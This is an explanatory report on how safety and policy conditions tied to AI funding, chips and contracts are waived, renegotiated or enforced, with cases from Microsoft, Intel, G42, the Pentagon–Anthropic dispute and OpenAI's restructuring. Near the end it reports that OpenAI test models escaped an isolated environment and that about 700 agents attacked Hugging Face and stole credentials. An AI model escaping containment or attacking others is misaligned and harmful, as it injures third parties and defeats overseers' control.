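Bank lending shows how a waived breach can still change behavior. A bank that waives a covenant breach may charge a fee, raise the interest rate, reduce the credit line or forbid certain spending. The company keeps its loan but is worse off than if it had not breached the covenant.

The earlier formula for when a lab complies assumed that a backer either withholds or does nothing. If the backer instead asks for something whenever it doesn't withhold, the expected penalty for a breach becomes

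d × (w × L + (1 − w) × F)

where F is what the waiver costs the lab. In the earlier example, d was 0.5, w was 0.2 and L was $1 billion, so the expected penalty was $100 million and the lab skipped tests that cost $200 million. If a waiver costs the lab $250 million, the expected penalty doubles to $200 million. That is just enough to make it run the tests, although the backer is no more likely to cut it off.

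Making the lab pay for a second team of testers is also an easier penalty for the backer to impose than a cut-off, because it costs the backer almost nothing.

But a lab that doubts it will be cut off can refuse to pay the price. A one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $200 million, so a lab that considers only the average would not pay $250 million to avoid it. The contract therefore has to set the price from the start, as Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic sets a higher interest rate. The lab then owes the money as a debt, and refusing to pay would be another breach.

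The terms of a waiver also matter. A bank that waives a breach on the condition that the company pay down debt reduces the risk the covenant was meant to control. If a compute provider accepts $250 million to waive a skipped safety test, the payment may deter the next breach, but the model remains untested. Requiring the lab to finish the test before the model reaches more users would deter the next breach and also get the model tested.

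### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company released them.

The best-known breach was by Microsoft, the backer. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without waiting for the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that some Bing users had seen results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The board approved it later.

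That approval worked like a waiver. No public account suggests that Microsoft had to give up anything in return, and a review after the test could not protect the people who had already used the model. The test was small and is not known to have caused serious harm, so the breach might have qualified as minor under the IMF's rules, although Microsoft could easily have asked for approval first.

OpenAI was badly placed to punish Microsoft, which gave it money and chips, so Microsoft had little to lose from the breach. OpenAI's directors were not told about the test either. According to Keach Hagey, who wrote a book about Sam Altman, one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway. She also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. This contributed to the distrust behind his brief removal in November 2023,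 so the breach may have had some consequences at OpenAI, but not for Microsoft.

A check that binds both the lab and its backer needs someone else to enforce it. Microsoft and OpenAI could have given an outside member of the board the power to block a release, or required the board to report every unapproved test to OpenAI's directors. Either measure would have made it harder for Microsoft to keep a breach secret, though neither would have made a breach impossible.

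### Intel exchanges milestones for shares

The US government's deal with the chipmaker Intel is a much larger case, although it concerned factories rather than AI safety. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes US chip manufacturing. Intel would receive the money as it met project milestones. The government could take money back in some circumstances and would share in unusually high profits.

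Intel had received $2.2 billion by early 2025, but it was struggling and had postponed the opening of its first new factory in Ohio from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. In August 2025 the Trump administration replaced much of the agreement it had inherited. The government would take 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government used no new money, drawing about $5.7 billion from the unpaid part of the grant and $3.2 billion from a separate program to make chips for the military.

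Intel no longer had to meet the project milestones and received the $5.7 billion within days. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in profits from it. Some restrictions remained, including limits on using the money for dividends or share buybacks and on expanding in certain countries.

In return for releasing Intel, the government got shares at $20.47 each when the market price was $24.80, a paper gain of about $1.9 billion. It also received the right to buy up to another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business fell below 51 percent. That right gives Intel a reason not to sell its factories, and the government can use it without proving a breach in court.

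The milestones were meant to get factories built, and owning shares in Intel doesn't ensure that. Intel could spend the $5.7 billion on its projects more slowly than the original agreement required and still keep all of it. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained little power to hurry the company. Supporters of the deal could answer that a bankrupt Intel would have built nothing, and that cash in 2025 was worth more to the project than a strict timetable. That is a reasonable defense of paying early, but it doesn't explain why the government dropped the milestones instead of postponing them.

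The backer also wanted the change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thought taxpayers should own part of a company they subsidized, and the new administration cared less about the terms its predecessor had negotiated. A condition therefore depends on whether the backer still wants it, as well as on the recipient's ownership. A government that makes chips conditional on safety tests could easily lose interest after an election. If a contract requires the tests, the next administration can release the lab by agreement, without a new law.

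### Repair or weakness

No contract can anticipate everything. A lab and its backer might agree on tests for a chatbot and find two years later that the lab is building robots. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and the parties fill the gaps by renegotiating. On this view, frequent waivers are a sign that a lender pays attention to circumstances. A lender that never granted them would have to penalize borrowers for events outside their control, such as the theft from Sri Lanka.

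Waivers can also mean that the lender gives in whenever enforcement becomes burdensome. Borrowers learn to expect this and sign promises they don't plan to keep. Kenya, for example, promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in return for funding.

The IMF's rising waiver rate has more than one plausible explanation. In its 2005 review, the IMF found that governments had become better at eventually carrying out the structural measures it had waived, which suggests that many waivers only gave them more time. But several of its directors thought frequent waivers were a sign of flaws in the programs, and some governments evidently agreed to long lists of conditions because they expected to be excused.

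A useful test is whether the backer would have accepted the exception before signing the deal. The IMF would surely have agreed that a theft of 0.002 percent of GDP should not end a $3 billion program. A compute provider would probably agree to extend a deadline if its chosen testers fell ill. It would not agree that the lab could skip the tests whenever a rival was about to release a better model, because that is when the condition matters most.

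The test is hard to apply honestly after a breach, since a backer with money at stake can convince itself that it would have agreed to almost anything. What the backer asks for in return is easier to observe:

| Case | Why the recipient missed or dropped the condition | What the backer obtained | Did this serve the condition's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka's missed payments | A cybercrime | New payment procedures and a new debt-management system | Yes |
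| A typical covenant breach | Weaker finances | Less borrowing and spending, and tighter terms | Yes, for the bank |
| Microsoft's test in India | Microsoft did not wait for approval | A review after the test | Only for later releases |
| Intel's milestones | Delays at Intel and a new administration's priorities | Shares, and a penalty if Intel sells its factories | Only partly |

One waiver for a late report may be sensible, but a third for the same report means that the deadline is wrong or that the lab is ignoring it. The backer should then change the deadline openly or enforce it.

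Safety conditions need stricter waiver rules than loan conditions do, because some breaches can't be repaired. A country that falls below its minimum reserves can rebuild them by the next review, so the IMF can treat the shortfall as temporary. If a lab publishes the weights of a dangerous model, other people will keep copies even if the lab withdraws it. A contract could therefore allow waivers only before a release, and require each one to have an expiry date and a written opinion from the outside testers. It could also give the decision to someone who owns no shares in the lab. A lab that released a model first and asked for a waiver afterwards would owe the full penalty, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

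## Government conditions on chips, licences and public computing

A government can remove a condition for a whole country at once, as the United States did for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July 2026. Two years earlier, the UAE's leading AI company, G42, had promised to give up Chinese equipment in return for American technology.

G42 builds data centers and AI models in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. US officials worried that G42, which had worked with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, might pass American technology to China. They could pressure the company because, from late 2023, exporters needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE.

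### What G42 promised

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments, but did not publish it. Reuters reported that the agreement included safeguards to stop Chinese organizations from using Microsoft's technology to train AI. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts.

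The US government therefore left part of the enforcement to Microsoft, which owned shares in G42 and sold it cloud services. Microsoft had little commercial reason to punish G42, but it needed export licenses for its own data centers in the UAE. Axios reported that one of these licenses, approved in late 2024, required Microsoft to keep out anyone working for an organization based in China.

Some evidence suggests that G42 complied. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments. However, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm in Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire, reportedly took over the fund that had held them, so the investments may have stayed within that empire.

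It is harder to confirm that G42 removed the Huawei equipment, because no inspection report is public. The US government apparently accepted G42's progress, since it kept approving chips. Microsoft says it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under President Biden, and that the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. Two months later, the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These approvals are weaker evidence than an audit, because the US also had diplomatic and commercial reasons to grant them.

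The Financial Times reported in 2025 that, according to US intelligence from 2022, technology from G42 had reached the Chinese military through Huawei and helped to extend the range of its missiles. If true, this happened before the Microsoft deal, so it would explain the conditions but would not breach them. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, days before President Trump took office. World Liberty denied any connection with US decisions on chips, but the report gave critics a reason to doubt that Washington had judged G42 on its security alone.

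### The UAE no longer needs most licenses

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that the UAE government and approved companies could buy advanced AI chips without a license. The approved list includes G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple and xAI for their operations in the country (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, a group of trusted export partners (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

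The reasons Freifeld quotes from the announcement concern the US-UAE alliance. The department cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security.

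The department also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, a state-backed UAE investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks.

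A license works like a tranche, since the government can refuse the next one if the recipient breaks its promises. G42 no longer has to return for approval, so to punish a breach the Commerce Department would have to publicly revoke a status it has already granted to an ally, which is harder than leaving an application unanswered. Microsoft's private agreement may still bind G42, but Microsoft now has less reason to fear for its own licenses if it overlooks a breach.

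### From a worldwide rule to separate deals

The Biden administration had tried to replace case-by-case licensing with one worldwide set of conditions. Its diffusion rule, issued on January 13, 2025, let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely and kept the ban on sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, not counting small orders and sales to approved companies.

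A company could have exceeded the cap by meeting standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and by reporting to the government. Large American cloud providers would also have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could have placed no more than a quarter outside the group of close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. A provider with one million chips could have put up to 70,000 in the UAE.

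Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Commerce has since set conditions country by country, and sometimes buyer by buyer:

| Date | US decision | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Required licenses for chips going to the UAE and many other countries | Set in each license |
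| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion rule | Country caps and security standards |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the diffusion rule | Existing license requirements stayed |
| November 2025 | Approved sales to G42 | Security and reporting |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | A cap on volume, checks on customers and tests of the chips |
| July 2026 | Exempted the UAE government and approved companies from licensing | Approval of the company |

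These conditions mostly concern who holds the chips and how well the holders protect them. The tests in the January 2026 rule cover only hardware, with an independent laboratory confirming that a chip is no more powerful than the seller says. The diffusion rule covered some AI models, but only by restricting the export of their weights. A company could meet all of these conditions and still release a model without testing whether it would help someone build a biological weapon.

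Guarding chips and weights still helps safety because it can keep both from people who would ignore every safety rule. But export conditions do not address carelessness at American labs, because the government wrote them to keep a rival country from catching up.

### How many chips go astray

Chip export rules have produced the best evidence of how often buyers evade a government's conditions on computing power. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, almost two thirds as many as SpaceX has at Colossus 1. The range is very wide because they started from reported smuggling operations and allowed for undiscovered ones.

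The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. The estimate covers only deals that reporters could trace, and it gives the value of the chips rather than the number.

Prosecutors have documented a smaller number of chips in more detail. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company admitted to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips if each cost $30,000. Other people in the scheme allegedly replaced the labels on chips with the name of an invented company. In a Florida case in November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over shipments that included about 400 older A100 chips.

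The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other people. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and secretly sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to get past inspections.

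In most of these cases, the smugglers evaded the license requirement by lying about where the chips were going, so nobody is accused of breaking a license's terms. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of whether a well-known company such as G42 keeps its promises, but they show how weak the checks on less visible buyers can be. In 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. If the allegations about dummy servers are true, even an inspector who visits may not detect missing chips without turning the machines on.

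### Federal land

One American condition came close to requiring safety tests. On January 14, 2025, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for large AI data centers. The developers would have to pay for construction, supply clean power, meet security standards, and evaluate the national security risks of the models developed there.

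The order did not last long enough to show whether labs would honor this condition. The departments were supposed to choose developers by the end of June 2025, but Trump revoked the order on July 23 before any lab had signed a lease under it. His replacement order also offers federal land, but it is meant to speed up permits and does not require model testing.

The threat behind the condition might have been weak in any case. Land is cheap compared with chips, so a lab that disliked the tests could have built on private land, as most do. Once a lab had built a data center worth billions of dollars, the government would have hesitated to evict it for skipping a test. A faster power connection would have been worth more to a lab than the land, and harder to replace.

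### Britain's public AI computer

Governments also run their own AI computers, mainly for researchers who can't afford to rent chips. Britain's most powerful is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces part of the grant agreement under which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body, paid for the machine.

The agreement lists AI safety research first among the computer's purposes, and users include the government's AI Security Institute. Commercial use is forbidden. Work that needs ethical approval must get it from the relevant body before starting. The university must check its partners for security risks, report misconduct investigations to UKRI within a month and, if asked, supply information on results for up to seven years after the grant ends.

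UKRI can inspect the university's records or appoint someone else to do so, but these inspections are meant to verify how the university spent the money. The project governed by the agreement does not include users' individual research projects. The University of Bristol has separate access terms for users, but the published grant terms do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. No case of a user losing access over safety has become public, which is unsurprising because the main grounds for removing someone would be commercial use or misconduct.

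A testing requirement for Isambard's users would probably apply to very few large models. If all of its chips worked on one model at 40 percent of an assumed top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, they would need about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations. Commercial labs, which do train models with that much computation, can't use the computer for their products. A public computer can support safety research, but it gives a government almost no influence over the companies that build the most powerful models.

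### The Pentagon punishes a supplier

Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can use its spending to make a lab less cautious. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can kill without a human decision.

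According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in the fall of 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

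Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to switch. Hegseth then announced that companies doing business with the military could not have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 4 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile foreign suppliers in mind.

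Anthropic's limits were also a condition, imposed by a supplier on its customer, but a weak one under the formula for when a lab complies. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so its chance of detecting a breach was close to zero, and it could not shut down a model after delivering it. It therefore had to rely on a promise from the Pentagon, which the Pentagon refused to make.

The Pentagon's threat was much stronger. Anthropic told the court that, if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The original contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic still did not give in, even though both d and w were near one. A lab that cares strongly about a safety measure may keep it despite a penalty that would make most companies drop it.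 Anthropic also had enough other revenue to take the risk.

### Both sides' arguments

Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belong to the president and the armed forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time to ask, which could lead to deaths in an emergency. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses.

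Anthropic replied that its objections came from knowing its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

That offer addresses much of the worry about dependence. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from a lab with fewer limits, and no court has questioned its right to do that. The harder issue is whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

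OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on the evening of the deadline. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by Mowshowitz, who sides with Anthropic, quotes wording that allows use for "all lawful purposes" and a later proposed addition that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also quotes Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official, who warns that government lawyers could argue that analyzing location data bought from companies is not "surveillance" as US intelligence law defines the word. A ban on "surveillance" might therefore permit much of what Anthropic had refused.

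### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge its actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her early in the case, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing.

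Judge Lin pointed to the government's behavior. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door. Agencies kept discussing cooperation on the company's newer Mythos model.

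On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant sabotage. The majority decided that the definition does not require a bad motive and that a supplier's actions matter more than its reasons, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

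At the hearing in May, two of the judges had doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, and one of them, Neomi Rao, had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling. She thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned that under the majority's reading a company becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

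The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The 2010 law in the California case refers to an "adversary", which helped Anthropic, and the judges in Washington deferred more to the military. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of purchases covered by the 2018 law under the September ruling, but the August ruling bars it from forcing its contractors to drop Anthropic in their other business.

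On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

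The administration is divided. A top Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist in September despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A lab in this position can't easily tell what would satisfy the government, so it has less reason to give in.

The dispute also affects other backers. If an investor made its next payment conditional on a ban on autonomous weapons, the lab could lose that payment by dropping the ban or lose its military business by keeping it. As long as the September ruling stands, the government can make the stronger threat.

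### When a condition outlasts a government

A condition is easiest for a new government to remove before anyone has acted on it. Biden issued the diffusion rule and the order on federal land in the last week of his term. The rule's main compliance date had not arrived and no company had signed a lease under the order, so Trump could cancel both without taking anything away from anyone. Nvidia, which had attacked the diffusion rule, welcomed its cancellation.

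By contrast, US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China began under Biden in 2022 and have continued under Trump, although he has loosened them. Trump already shared Biden's aim of staying ahead of China, and had restricted sales to Huawei during his first term.

British computing policy shows that a signed and funded agreement can help a project survive a change of government. The terms of Isambard's grant date from 2023, under a Conservative government, and the computer opened fully in July 2025 under Labour. In August 2024, Labour shelved a larger computer planned for Edinburgh. The Conservatives had announced £800 million for it but had not set the money aside. Labour revived the Edinburgh project in 2025 on its own terms.

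A contract protects a condition only if at least one party wants to keep it. The Trump administration and Intel agreed to drop the milestones in Intel's subsidy because both preferred the new deal. A lab leasing federal land would likewise have been happy for a new government to release it from safety tests, and Biden's order gave nobody else the right to object. Microsoft's agreement with G42 is a little more secure, because Microsoft remains a party to it when the president changes.

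Although a law is more durable because only Congress can repeal it, a later government may use it for a different purpose. Congress passed the two supply chain laws to guard against sabotage, but the Trump administration used them against an American company that wanted limits on surveillance and weapons. Legislators who give a government the power to cut off labs over safety should define the grounds narrowly, because they can't choose who will hold that power later.

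Whether compliance outlasts a condition also depends on the kind of action required. Once G42 had replaced its Huawei equipment, putting it back would have cost money, so the change could survive even after the licensing requirement ended. Labs, by contrast, have to repeat safety testing for each new model, and a new government can end the practice simply by no longer asking for the results.

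## Enforcing a condition after the money is spent

An investor has less to withhold after each payment, while a compute provider can always withhold capacity because a lab uses it every day. Suppose an investor promises a lab $1 billion in four equal instalments, and the contract requires one round of safety tests that costs the lab $200 million. If the lab skips the tests, the investor has a 50% chance of noticing, and would then stop paying 90% of the time. If the tests are due before the first instalment, the lab could lose the whole $1 billion. The expected penalty is $450 million, which is more than the tests cost, so the lab runs them. If the tests are due before the last instalment, the lab could lose only $250 million. The expected penalty falls to about $113 million, so the lab skips them. The investor could hold back more of the money until the end, but a lab that has chips to pay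 for will want it early.

Other sources of money weaken the threat in the same way. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's registration that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Losing the $15 billion that Amazon has yet to provide would not stop Anthropic's work soon. But he also puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the company may well need new backers, who could set their own terms.

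### What a backer can still do

Once it has paid, a backer needs rights that don't depend on withholding:

| Remedy | Who can use it | What they must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | A party to the contract | A breach, and the loss it caused them | Often years, if the lab fights the claim |
| Repayment | An investor or lender whose contract allows it | The event that the contract names | Weeks, or years if the lab refuses |
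| Higher interest | A lender whose contract allows it | The event that the contract names | Usually from the next interest period |
| Board rights | Directors, or whoever appoints them | Nothing, but they need enough votes | Days |
| Regulatory action | An attorney general or agency | A breach of a law or of an agreement with the state | Months or years |
| Court order | A party to the contract, or a regulator | A breach, and usually harm that money can't repair | Weeks or months for a temporary order |

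Damages are a poor remedy for breaking a safety condition because they compensate the party that sues for its own loss, and an investor may lose nothing when a lab skips a test for dangerous abilities. A contract can set the amount of damages in advance, but American courts generally won't enforce an amount that punishes the lab instead of estimating the investor's loss.

An investor with a right to repayment does not have to prove a loss. In the example, a right to reclaim the full $1 billion after the last instalment would deter the lab if the investor recovered the money after at least 40 percent of the breaches it noticed. However, a lab that has spent the money on chips may be unable to repay it, and an investor that bankrupts the lab also wipes out the value of its own shares. Higher interest during a breach period, like Broadcom's, is easier to collect because the lender adds it to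 the debt. In practice, lenders often use a breach to renegotiate.

Directors can act fastest because they can dismiss a chief executive without proving anything in court. But the dismissal has to last, and OpenAI's directors had to take Sam Altman back within a week.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a role that no investor had, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, hired an independent financial adviser, and announced on October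 28, 2025 that she would not object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached his own agreement with OpenAI the day before.

OpenAI could have lost $20 billion if it didn't get both decisions before SoftBank's year-end deadline, which gave the attorneys general leverage. After they consented, they were in much the same position as an investor that has paid in full.

The terms rely heavily on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's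 board meetings but may not serve as a director. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

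The memorandum includes no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the attorney general keeps all existing powers over charities. Both attorneys general made their consent depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and can ask a court to intervene, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

How much an attorney general would have to prove depends on the term. A missed notice would be obvious, but showing that directors had weighed profits in a safety decision would require emails or testimony. OpenAI's promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens" is so loose that almost any measure would satisfy it. The notice period may be the most useful term because it lets the state ask for a court order before a change takes effect, and a court would probably be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in billions of dollars.

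### OpenAI's first year under the agreements

The best evidence of compliance comes from Kolter, who testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Its requests for more data had delayed other models too, and he reported no resistance from OpenAI. The committee can therefore hold back a model in practice, although the company has not said which models the committee delayed or why.

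Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in an otherwise critical review. The review mainly concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment. About 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stolen credentials and private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.

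OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but nobody has made public whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The agreements cover the development of models as well as their release, but the power to halt a release does little to prevent harm during testing. A committee of part-time directors can review a finished model, but it would need staff to monitor training and testing. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone for that work, though the nonprofit had hired people to give away money.

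The committee's decisions also depend on risk thresholds that OpenAI sets itself in its Preparedness Framework. As of September, the company had not updated the framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it yearly. OpenAI did pause some training when its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking. But the framework contained no safeguards for a model at that level, so the company had to devise them at the time.

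The nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors, which makes it harder for the nonprofit to supervise the company. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had not named one. It had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a business that is a notable OpenAI customer. When the restructuring took effect, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the company had not answered questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

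In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), even these critics called the agreements a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, mainly for requiring directors to put the mission first in safety decisions.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce a condition on money he had given years earlier. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and donated about $38 million to it, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. At first he gave $5 million a quarter, and he also paid rent on the lab's offices.

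While Musk was still donating to OpenAI, he could threaten to withhold money, and in September 2017 he did. The other founders were considering a for-profit company. He told them either to leave or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and another founder, Greg Brockman, gave similar assurances. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they were running a for-profit "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

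Musk ended his quarterly gifts but paid the rent until September 2020. By then he had little leverage left, because OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property and employees to its capped-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft's $1 billion was about 26 times everything Musk gave.

Musk sued in August 2024, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use property for a stated charitable purpose. He said he gave on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he also wanted OpenAI to lose its for-profit status.

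Musk's case narrowed before the trial. He began with 26 claims, and in April 2026 four remained against OpenAI, according to the company's court filing (OpenAI, 2026): breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (misusing a relationship of trust) and unjust enrichment. The judge had dismissed the claims Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf because he had no standing, or legal right, to seek remedies for it. California's attorney general had also refused to let him sue in the state's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

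Musk asked for an order blocking OpenAI's restructuring in November 2024, and the judge refused it in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her finding that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up". At an earlier hearing, she asked why Musk gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer answered that Musk and Altman were very close at the time and their relationship was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).

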